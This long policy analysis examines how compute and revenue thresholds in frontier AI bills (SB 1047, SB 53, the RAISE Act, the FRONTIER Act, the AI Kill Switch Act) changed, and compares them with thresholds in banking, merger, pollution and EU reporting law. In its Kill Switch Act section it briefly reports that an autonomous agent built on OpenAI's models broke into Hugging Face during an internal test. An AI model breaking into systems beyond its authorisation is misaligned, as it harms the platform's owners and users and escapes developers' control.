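Public opinion moved against the industry as it grew. NDTV Profit reports an NBC exit poll in which two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In the campaign's final weeks, the industry's largest network kept mostly to safe seats. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. If that is accurate, many voters now care enough about the issue to vote on it, which is Olson's test.

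The largest gap in Callander's account is that it leaves out the opposition that growth can create. He expects growth to bring an industry political power. Growth did bring AI companies more money, but it also reduced public sympathy for them. Data centres gave the industry a presence in more places but did not make it popular there. Miller and colleagues describe Texas and Ohio as centrepieces of the construction boom, and Democrats in both states used voters' unease about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents.

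Still, voters who want fewer data centres may not want a lower compute threshold. A legislator could satisfy them by making data centres pay more for electricity, without changing the rules on frontier models. The exit poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so it doesn't show how many voters had model safety in mind. Anger about electricity bills may fade once the bills fall, but developers will care about the threshold as long as they have to comply with it.

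The election gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Leading the Future's spokesman responded that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". With 56 seats, Democrats are four votes short of that, and they would need about 30 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to override a Trump veto. Opponents of a federal threshold can therefore still block it after losing an election badly.

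The same rules protect the state thresholds that already exist. To override them by statute, the industry would need a bill that could pass a Democratic House and win 60 votes in the Senate. On 19 November, just over two weeks after the election, a Democratic sponsor of the main House bill on frontier AI proposed changing it to leave stronger state laws in force. Her Republican co-sponsor hadn't agreed to the changes by the end of the month. The timing suggests that the election gave her more bargaining power, but we can't tell from it whether that power came from voters' views on AI or only from her party's new majority.

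## How far have legislatures moved AI thresholds from their drafters' designs?

American legislators have spent almost three years rewriting frontier AI bills, and nearly every rewrite has kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. They changed the exemptions and duties instead, so a bill could keep its threshold and still do much less than its sponsor intended. In Congress, some of the latest changes have gone the other way.

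### The first numbers

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about models they trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23. No legislature had voted on the order, so Donald Trump could revoke it without a vote, which he did on his first day back in office in January 2025. In terms of the earlier voting example, an executive order is like a law passed by a chamber with one member, and it is stable only while the sitting president supports it.

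The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act had no tier or threshold for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out while the proposal was still under negotiation, and CSIS describes the EU scrambling in 2023 to make the law fit generative models. Negotiators settled on a presumption at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Biden's figure, and that number is still in the Act. This is the clearest case of negotiation widening a law. The Act doesn't require outside evaluations, though, and CSIS notes that the subject is controversial in Europe too.

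### SB 1047 and its missing clause

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its first text covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much compute in 2024.

The second test was in effect a capability threshold. If training methods improve about threefold a year, a model would have needed only about 10^25.5 operations to meet it a year later, and about 10^25 after two years. The test would have covered developers at lower and lower levels of compute without any vote.

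The legislature deleted that clause and added a test of cost. In the amended version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes, training also had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A cost test moves in the opposite direction because computing gets cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26. If the price halved, it would buy almost 2.9 × 10^26, and models below that would drop out of the law. So SB 1047 began with a threshold that would have fallen automatically and ended with one that would have risen automatically. The figure of 10^26 was in the text the whole time. (From 2027, a new state body would have set the compute figure, but the $100 million would have stayed.)

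There were good reasons to delete the clause. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, but can only guess how well the model will do on benchmarks. By 2027 the clause might also have covered university projects and small companies whose models matched the best of 2024 but were well behind the best of 2027. The deletion matters more if the law was meant to catch dangerous models than if it was meant to cover whichever models were the most advanced at the time.

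The amendments also softened the main duty. The first version required developers to give reasonable assurance that their models would not cause serious harm, and the final version required them to take reasonable care. But the bill still required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it placed obligations on companies that rent out computing power. CSIS calls the shutdown requirement one of the bill's most controversial provisions. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes it.

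Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The clause that the legislature had deleted would have addressed part of that objection. It's hard to know how much this objection influenced the veto, because developers had also lobbied hard against the bill's duties, and a governor can choose which reason to give for a veto.

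### What California kept

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a disclosure bill. By July it had a compute threshold, and amendments that month added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid burdening startups, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The same amendments called for developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down in an emergency, but did not require them to have that ability.

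The later amendments cut more of the bill. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the legislature met opponents' concerns by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. It also removed models below the compute threshold from the bill, along with the attorney general's power to adjust a definition. The committee had passed an earlier version by ten votes to none, so the concessions were presumably for people with power later in the process, including a governor who had vetoed the last attempt.

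SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee stresses that the bill sets no particular standard for how well they must manage them. A developer that honestly published a poor plan and followed it would comply.

### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 was finished. The act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, and it also covered distilled models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments of March 2026 replaced these definitions with California's, including the $500 million revenue threshold.

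An early version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluations, but the requirement met fierce opposition and the signed text omits it. New York did keep one rule that is stricter than California's. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. A company that must meet New York's deadline gains little from California's longer one, so it may in practice report to both states within 72 hours.

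By 2026 the California and New York laws had become the model for other states, so Illinois's SB 315 is better compared with them than with its own first draft. SB 315 has a similar structure but requires yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028, which California and New York had considered and dropped. This suggests that legislatures do not always weaken frontier bills.

Utah's HB 286 had the same two thresholds as SB 53, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots would also have needed a plan for protecting children. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The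 bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, had withdrawn it, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He plans to reintroduce it in the coming session. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, so opposing the White House on AI doesn't seem to have hurt him much.

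CSIS concludes from the state record that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. SB 1047 and SB 53 fit that pattern, but the Utah and Illinois bills fit it less well, since Utah's modest bill died and Illinois's more demanding one passed. Opponents of the Utah bill could stop it entirely, so they had no need to negotiate over its revenue threshold or reporting deadline.

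### The federal line

Congress has so far argued more about who may set thresholds than about where to set them. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ban on state AI laws, President Trump tried to restrain the states by executive order. His December order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that neither the order nor the FTC statement is a statute. The task force may still have influenced Colorado. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits brought by xAI and the Justice Department, the state replaced its 2024 AI Act with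 a lighter law based on notices.

The first serious federal threshold came in June 2026, in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its main authors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The heavier duties would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that, in return, the draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years.

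That exchange divided people who wanted regulation. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but says it would do more harm than good as written because it would displace so much state law. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers also opposed the three-year freeze.

The revenue threshold also had a gap. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* pointed out that a very well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell, such as Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence, would escape the heavier duties.

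A single bill that broad would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into eleven bills (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
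|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

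The revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies. Compared with the June draft, a much smaller company can now fall under the framework and audit rules if it spends enough. But a company must meet both the revenue and spending tests, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion and earned nothing would still not count as large. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes a draft that Anthropic sent to members of Congress and the framework behind it. Anthropic's framework covers developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, so a developer with no revenue could still be covered.

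The threshold for the heaviest duty, outside verification, rose instead. The June draft required every developer with more than $500 million in revenue to undergo verification twice a year, while the July bill required it only of the very largest developers. This change follows the principle that heavier duties should have higher thresholds.

The bill also narrowed preemption. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. That change won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But those three areas make up most of the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, so the narrower clause would still displace most existing state thresholds.

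Trahan's proposal of 19 November would let the stronger state laws stand, broaden incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. According to Lau and colleagues, she may go ahead without Obernolte.

State and federal laws can still be hard to compare under a federal floor. Suppose a state required only a short report from every developer above 10^25.5 operations, while the federal law required audits above 10^26. The state law would cover more models but require less for each. Somebody would have to decide whether it was more protective, and Broadband Breakfast lists that as an open question.

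Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act was introduced. Both of its thresholds are in dollars. It covers a system that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and, if the operator offers it to others, earned the operator at least $500 million the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a covered system after an incident. As with the cost test in SB 1047, developers can use more computation before reaching the $100 million threshold as prices fall.

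The bill's exemptions may matter more than either figure. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began during an internal test, with a model OpenAI had not released. So it's unclear whether the bill would apply to the break-in.

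At the start of December 2026, the FRONTIER Act was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Kill Switch Act was in the Homeland Security Committee. Trahan had not released the text of her revised bill. A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, was an outline that its sponsors had published on the same day as Trahan's changes. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as another federal floor, with emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

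Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January. Obernolte had hoped for a floor vote in December. On 1 December, at a debate in Washington on preemption, Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and the head of a privacy group didn't expect a bill to become law in that time.

### Why duties moved more than the number

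| Rule | Original threshold | Latest threshold | Change in duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | 10^26 | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | None for general-purpose models | Presumption at 10^25 | Added duties for the most capable models | Law since 2024 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, or equivalent performance | 10^26 and $100m training cost | Softer standard of care; shutdown duty kept | Vetoed in September 2024 |
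| California SB 53 | Compute only | 10^26; more duties above $500m revenue | Audits dropped | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 and $100m computing cost; distilled models | California's definitions | Outside evaluations dropped | Signed in December 2025, amended in March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compared here with SB 53 | Heavier duties for large frontier developers | Yearly audits added | Law since July 2026 |
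| Utah HB 286 | 10^26; more duties above $500m revenue | Same | None | Died in 2026; sponsor plans to return |
| FRONTIER Act | June draft: more duties above $500m revenue | 10^26, with two higher tiers for revenue and spending | Outside verification limited to the largest; emergency orders | In committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $100m training cost and $500m revenue | Same | None | In committee |

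Legislatures have changed the compute threshold least. California's two bills, New York's and Utah's all kept it at 10^26 operations for as long as they lasted, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same number. Legislatures changed exemptions more, mostly so that the bills covered fewer developers, and they changed developers' duties most. SB 1047 would have required developers in California to be able to shut down their models, while SB 53, a year later, mainly required them to publish documents.

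One likely reason is that developers disagree about thresholds but all prefer lighter duties. In the earlier example, Large, Middle and Small each wanted a different threshold, but lighter duties would have helped whichever of them the law covered. An industry group representing all three can therefore ask for lighter duties without annoying any of them. This is an inference from the pattern, as the committee papers don't show who asked for which change.

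It is also politically easier to exempt companies by raising a revenue threshold than by raising a compute threshold. Raising a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations would exempt some of the richest companies in the world, which would attract critical headlines. Raising a revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million helps smaller companies, and legislators like to be seen helping them.

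Keeping the number didn't keep coverage the same, though. Because of drift, 10^26 covers more models now than it did when Biden chose it.

### What happened to licensing

Licensing had powerful supporters in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive asked Congress for it, but no American legislature has since passed a licence for frontier models. In its 2026 blueprint for federal law, OpenAI asks for evaluations of severe risks, comparable reports, outside audits and a gate on government procurement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute worries mainly that these requirements depend on unstated prerequisites. A procurement gate is much weaker than a licence because it would presumably affect only what the government buys.

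In 2026, the White House considered requiring something like a licence for some AI models. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then said the administration was studying an order under which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". Two months earlier, the White House had opposed Utah's much milder bill.

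The order Trump signed in June asked some companies to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review their frontier models before release, as Mitchell reports in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

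A voluntary review gives officials information about a model but no power to stop it. However, CSIS reports that on 12 June the government used export controls to stop anyone who wasn't a US citizen from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. At that point, Congress had barely started to discuss whether the president should be able to restrict models.

Emergency orders have become the main alternative to licensing in Congress. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding. The developer could challenge the final order at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* says the bill is still mainly about visibility, but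 now has "a big stick attached".

Licensing keeps even a harmless model off the market until an agency approves it, whereas an emergency power leaves a dangerous model on the market if the agency is too overworked to act. Officials must also recognise the danger in time to use an emergency power, and some catastrophes may give no warning.

Anthropic's draft bill would make stopping a model harder still. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and could seek one only if the model posed a near-term risk of causing harm in one of a few listed ways, on the scale that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents leading laboratories recently disclosed did that much harm. But a court would be judging the harm a model might do next, so past incidents don't settle how often it would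 grant an order.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something closer to a licence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists them in detail. Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and officials could block a model that failed to meet safety standards matched to its abilities. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

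This would cover the pre-release stage that the EU's compute threshold was meant to cover, and it would make capability the test for the strictest duties. Charlie Bullock, who had criticised the June draft, liked many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying that the only federal bill the company had backed did none of these things. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project argue against the idea itself because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so official approval could give companies credit for safety they haven't earned.

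Some proposals are stricter. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, wants AI companies to hold charters like those of national banks. Congress would have to approve any company worth at least $1 billion, and a new authority would approve the rest (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Each large developer would need its own majority in Congress, so a licence would have more opponents to get past than under almost any other design. Her plan is a framework that she hasn't introduced as a bill. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright.

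Simulations are a poor substitute for actual votes as evidence of how legislatures change AI thresholds. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models predict what happens to a policy from public records that predate the decision. A model predicts whether the policy passes, which of 34 kinds of organisation or group it affects, and whether each gains or loses. Human annotators labelled 679 cases for the main set, and the tests use cases from 2024 onwards.

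If such a system predicted that a frontier licence would fail, the prediction would only show how a language model interprets the record, since no legislator would have voted. The record also consists mostly of licensing proposals that failed, and a model may have learned about those failures in training. Le and colleagues acknowledge that keeping later events out of a model's instructions doesn't remove them from what it learned in training. They also warn that a policy's outcome is correlated with where it was proposed, so a model can predict well by learning which governments usually pass policies.

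Companies have found it hard to keep even their own rules. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities, a kind of private capability threshold. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Nobody outside the company could veto the change. Nine months later, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company can still choose to slow down, but its competitors and the public can rely on such case-by-case decisions much less than on a rule.

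### Did the amendments make the laws worse?

The difference between a law's first draft and its final text measures how much politics worsened it only if the first draft was the best version, and there's no particular reason to think it was. A sponsor may ask for more than she wants because she expects to make concessions, or for less because she fears a veto. Wiener wrote SB 53 soon after the governor vetoed his SB 1047, so even the first draft of SB 53 was partly a response to politics.

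In the illustrative example, a first draft with a threshold of 10^25.5 would be worth $740 million a year. If opponents forced the threshold to 10^26, they would add $160 million to that, whatever their motives. If the draft had instead started at 10^26 and the same opponents had raised it to 10^26.5, society would have lost $200 million. In the legislative record, both amendments would look like a committee raising a threshold to satisfy companies that don't want to comply.

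The same goes for duties. Suppose an amendment to the illustrative law replaced audits with disclosure, cutting the cost of compliance from $10 million to $2 million a model. At a threshold of 10^26, the law covers 30 models a year. With audits, it avoided $1.2 billion of harm and was worth $900 million after compliance costs. If disclosure avoided nine-tenths as much harm, the law would be worth $1.02 billion. If it avoided only half as much, the law would be worth $540 million. The amendment is an improvement as long as disclosure avoids more than four-fifths of the harm that audits did, a fraction we can't learn from a committee analysis showing that audits were removed.

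One criticism of the amendments doesn't require exact figures. When a duty costs less to meet, there is more reason to apply it to more models. In both versions of the disclosure law above, the best threshold falls to 10^25.5, because covering each of the 40 models in the next band now avoids at least $3 million of harm and costs $2 million. California instead raised its revenue threshold fivefold in the same round of amendments that dropped the audits. Smaller companies may find even a short report expensive, which would justify some exemption, but dropping the audits weakened the case for a larger one.

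Illinois may provide some of the missing evidence after 2028, when its developers publish their first audits. If auditors find problems that the companies' own documents left out, that would suggest California gave up something valuable by not requiring audits. The comparison will be imperfect because the same few companies operate in both states, and an audit that Illinois requires can make a model safer in California too.

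## How long have numerical thresholds lasted in other fields of law?

Thresholds for frontier AI date only from 2023, so it is too early to tell how long they will last. Other fields of law have used numerical thresholds for decades, and the thresholds in four of those fields have had very different histories.

| Rule | Original threshold | Threshold in 2026 | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank supervision | $50 billion in assets (2010) | $250 billion, with some rules from $100 billion | An act of Congress in 2018 |
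| US merger notification | Deals above $15 million (1976) | Deals above $133.9 million | An act of Congress in 2000, then a yearly index |
| US air pollution permits for new plants | 100 or 250 tons a year (1977) | The same | Nothing; the Supreme Court rejected an agency's higher figure in 2014 |
| EU sustainability reporting | Two of: 250 employees, €40 million turnover, €20 million in assets (2022) | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | An EU directive in 2026 |

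### The $50 billion line for banks

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act to make a large bank's failure less likely to bring down others. The Congressional Research Service's *S. 2155 and Enhanced Regulation for Large Banks* explains that the act's stricter rules began at $10 billion or $50 billion in assets, depending on the rule. Banks above $50 billion had to pass stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve checks whether a bank could survive a severe recession, and hold more assets they could sell quickly.

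Midsize banks wanted a higher threshold. In 2015 the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which had about $40 billion in assets and was growing, asked the Senate to raise it. Some supporters of strict regulation also thought $50 billion was too low, including Daniel Tarullo, then the Federal Reserve governor in charge of bank supervision, and Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after.

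Congress raised the threshold in 2018, as the Congressional Research Service describes in *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (S. 2155)* (2018). Banks with more than $250 billion in assets stayed under the full rules. Those with between $100 billion and $250 billion faced only the Federal Reserve's stress tests, though the Fed could apply other rules to them individually. Those with between $50 billion and $100 billion were exempted from almost all the rules. Supporters called this targeted relief, while opponents, according to the report, said it weakened important protections to benefit large and profitable banks.

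Adjusting for inflation would have raised the threshold to only about $58 billion by 2018, so Congress was changing the policy as well as updating the number. The bill passed the Senate 67 to 31, with support from 16 Democrats and an independent. Part of its appeal came from its other provisions. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2018) noted that the act mainly benefited community banks with $10 billion or less in assets. Every state has community banks, so a senator could support local lenders and raise the threshold for much larger ones in the same vote.

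SVB then grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and it failed in March 2023.

### Did the higher threshold matter?

The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of the failure seven weeks later. Its first three findings were that SVB's managers had failed to manage the bank's risks, that supervisors hadn't appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and that supervisors had done too little about the problems they did find. The fourth concerned the weaker rules. According to a passage of the review quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), stricter requirements might not have saved the bank but would probably have made it more resilient.

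The review's strongest evidence is its calculation that, under the older rules, SVB would have been about 9 per cent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17 per cent short in February 2023. It would have had to fix the shortfall, and its supervisors would have had a clear reason to intervene.

American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* accepts the criticisms of managers and supervisors but disputes the blame placed on the 2018 reform. It points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate increases. Those increases did cause the losses, but bank rules exist to help banks survive such shocks, so both explanations could be right.

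A better argument against blaming the threshold is that the old rules were poorly suited to this failure. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in one day and tried to withdraw about $100 billion the next, much faster than the liquidity rules were designed to handle. The main stress-test scenario for 2022 also featured falling interest rates, so passing it would have revealed little about how a bank would fare when rates rose.

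The 2018 act also let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to a bank of SVB's eventual size, but the Federal Reserve made little use of that power. KQED reported that the review found that rule changes in 2019 and a shift toward less assertive supervision let the bank's problems fester. Michael Barr, who led the review, was partly judging his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who had overseen those changes and whose approach Barr rejected. However, the review also criticised the staff Barr now supervised.

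The 2019 rules gave growing banks time to adjust. SVB passed $100 billion in assets in 2020, but its first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024, and the bank failed before then. A threshold can therefore be set at the right level and still take effect too late for a company that grows quickly.

Within days of the failure, several members of Congress introduced a bill to reverse the 2018 changes, but it didn't pass. The $50 billion threshold lasted eight years, and the one that replaced it has now lasted just as long, despite one of the largest bank failures in American history. This fits the earlier account of blocking intervals, since raising the threshold took 60 votes in the Senate and lowering it again would too.

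Banking also has many thresholds. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* notes that rules on governance and auditing tighten at $500 million in assets and again at $1 billion, while banks below $3 billion can qualify for less frequent examinations. It describes these thresholds as the result of ad hoc decisions, made law by law. Congress can change one threshold without reopening the others, but the combined effect of so many is hard to see.

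### An index for mergers

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to tell the government about large mergers before completing them, so that officials can challenge any that would harm competition. It originally applied to deals worth more than $15 million if the companies involved were large enough. The $15 million threshold stayed the same for 24 years while prices tripled, so the law gradually covered deals that were smaller in real terms.

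By 2000 businesses wanted relief, and a merger boom had brought the agencies 4,926 notifications in a single year. Congress raised the threshold to $50 million. Inflation since 1976 would have justified about $45 million, so this increase, unlike the one for banks, was mostly an inflation adjustment.

The agencies had a reason to resist, because filing fees funded much of their budgets and they would now receive fewer filings. The act replaced the flat fee of $45,000 with fees that rose with the size of the deal. The new fees resemble the payments to losers in the example of the five legislators, but they were easier to arrange because Congress could write them into the same act.

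Notifications fell to 1,187 by 2002, partly because the boom had ended. Officials could still challenge a small merger, but they had to learn about it in some other way. Thomas Wollmann's 2019 paper *Stealth Consolidation* compared newly exempt deals with larger deals that still required notice. Investigations of the exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors became more common among them. Companies therefore seem to have responded to the exemption, even though the same kinds of mergers were still illegal.

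The 2000 act also required the Federal Trade Commission to adjust the threshold each year, starting in 2005, to track gross national product. The threshold reached $133.9 million in 2026. It would be below $90 million if it had tracked consumer prices, because national output grows faster than prices. The choice of index has therefore raised the threshold in real terms for two decades without further legislation.

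Congress has kept the index for more than twenty years. The main dispute is now over what companies must submit. In 2024 the agencies adopted a much longer notification form, and the US Chamber of Commerce sued to stop it. As with the AI bills, agreeing on a threshold left open how heavy the duties above it should be.

### Tons of pollution

The Clean Air Act requires anyone building a large source of pollution to get a permit first and install the best available controls. Since 1977 the permit programme has applied to plants that could emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant. Those thresholds suit pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, which only large industrial plants emit in such quantities.

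Burning fuel, however, produces so much carbon dioxide that a large apartment building or a school could exceed 250 tons. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases counted as air pollutants under the act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set greenhouse gas standards for cars. It concluded that these standards brought the gases into the permit programme as well. By its estimate, construction permit applications would have risen from about 800 a year to almost 82,000, and operating permits, under a related programme, from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million.

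In 2010 the EPA tried to avoid this by raising the threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons a year for new plants. Industry groups and several states sued. They argued that the absurd result of applying the lower figures to carbon dioxide showed that Congress had never meant greenhouse gases to trigger the permits at all.

In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the EPA could not replace clear numbers in a statute with its own, or require a permit because of greenhouse gases alone. But by seven votes to two, the court let it require greenhouse gas controls at plants that needed a permit anyway because of other pollutants. Those plants produced about 83 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, compared with about 86 per cent for the plants covered under the EPA's approach, so the ruling reduced coverage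 only slightly.

The original figures are still in the act's text almost fifty years later, and by that measure they are the most durable of the four. They lasted partly because the court exempted a pollutant they didn't suit, so their survival doesn't show that they suited every problem the law came to address.

### Sustainability reports that few companies wrote

In 2022 the EU adopted the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which requires companies to report on matters such as emissions and working conditions. An older directive covered about 11,700 companies, mostly listed firms, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees. The new one was to cover about 50,000, including every company that met two of three thresholds: 250 employees, €40 million in turnover and €20 million in assets. The European Parliament approved it by 525 votes to 60.

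The first companies, mostly those already covered by the older directive, reported in 2025. By then business groups and several governments, including France's and Germany's, wanted relief from the requirements. A 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had criticised the burden of reporting rules, and that year's European elections had moved the Parliament to the right.

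In February 2025, the European Commission proposed limiting the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and either more than €50 million in turnover or more than €25 million in assets. It estimated that this would remove about 80 per cent of companies from the directive. The EU first postponed reporting for companies that hadn't yet started. The Parliament and member states then narrowed the directive further than the Commission had proposed, keeping the 1,000-employee threshold but also requiring turnover above €450 million. The Parliament approved these thresholds in December 2025 by 428 votes to 218, and the member states adopted them in February 2026.

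The law was meant to quadruple the number of companies reporting but ended up reducing it. If the Commission's estimate was right, even its own proposal would have left about 10,000 companies reporting, fewer than the older directive had covered.

Inflation played almost no part. The Commission could already adjust the financial thresholds for inflation, and in 2023 it raised them by a quarter. The increase removed one reason to reopen the law but didn't help companies that objected to the duties themselves. Once the Commission reopened the law, the Parliament and member states could rewrite its proposal, unlike the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's extreme case.

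The postponement also meant that most of the newly covered companies never had to publish a report. Some had already spent money preparing, but far fewer had paid the full costs of complying, after which a competitor's exemption would seem unfair. This made the threshold easier to raise than it would have been a few years later.

### What studies of many laws find

Four cases are too few to show which laws generally last. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied why some significant laws passed by the US Congress keep their original form while later Congresses soon amend others. They related a law's chance of being amended to political conditions when it passed and afterward, to court decisions and to features of the law itself.

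Laws were more likely to be amended if they passed under divided government or if the House and Senate disagreed ideologically. Maltzman and Shipan conclude that a strong, unified coalition can write a law that protects its policy from later change, and that laws written by diverse coalitions are less durable. This goes against the common advice to seek bipartisan support to make a law last.

In a later project funded by the National Science Foundation, Maltzman and Shipan again found that unified government and similar chambers helped laws last, but they also found that less divisive and less complex laws lasted longer. These findings are compatible. Few people will try to repeal a law that almost nobody opposes, but a law that opponents accept only after hard bargaining may contain provisions that each side hopes to remove later. Counting votes from both parties doesn't show which kind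 of law it is. The EU directive passed with a very large majority but lost most of its coverage in just over three years.

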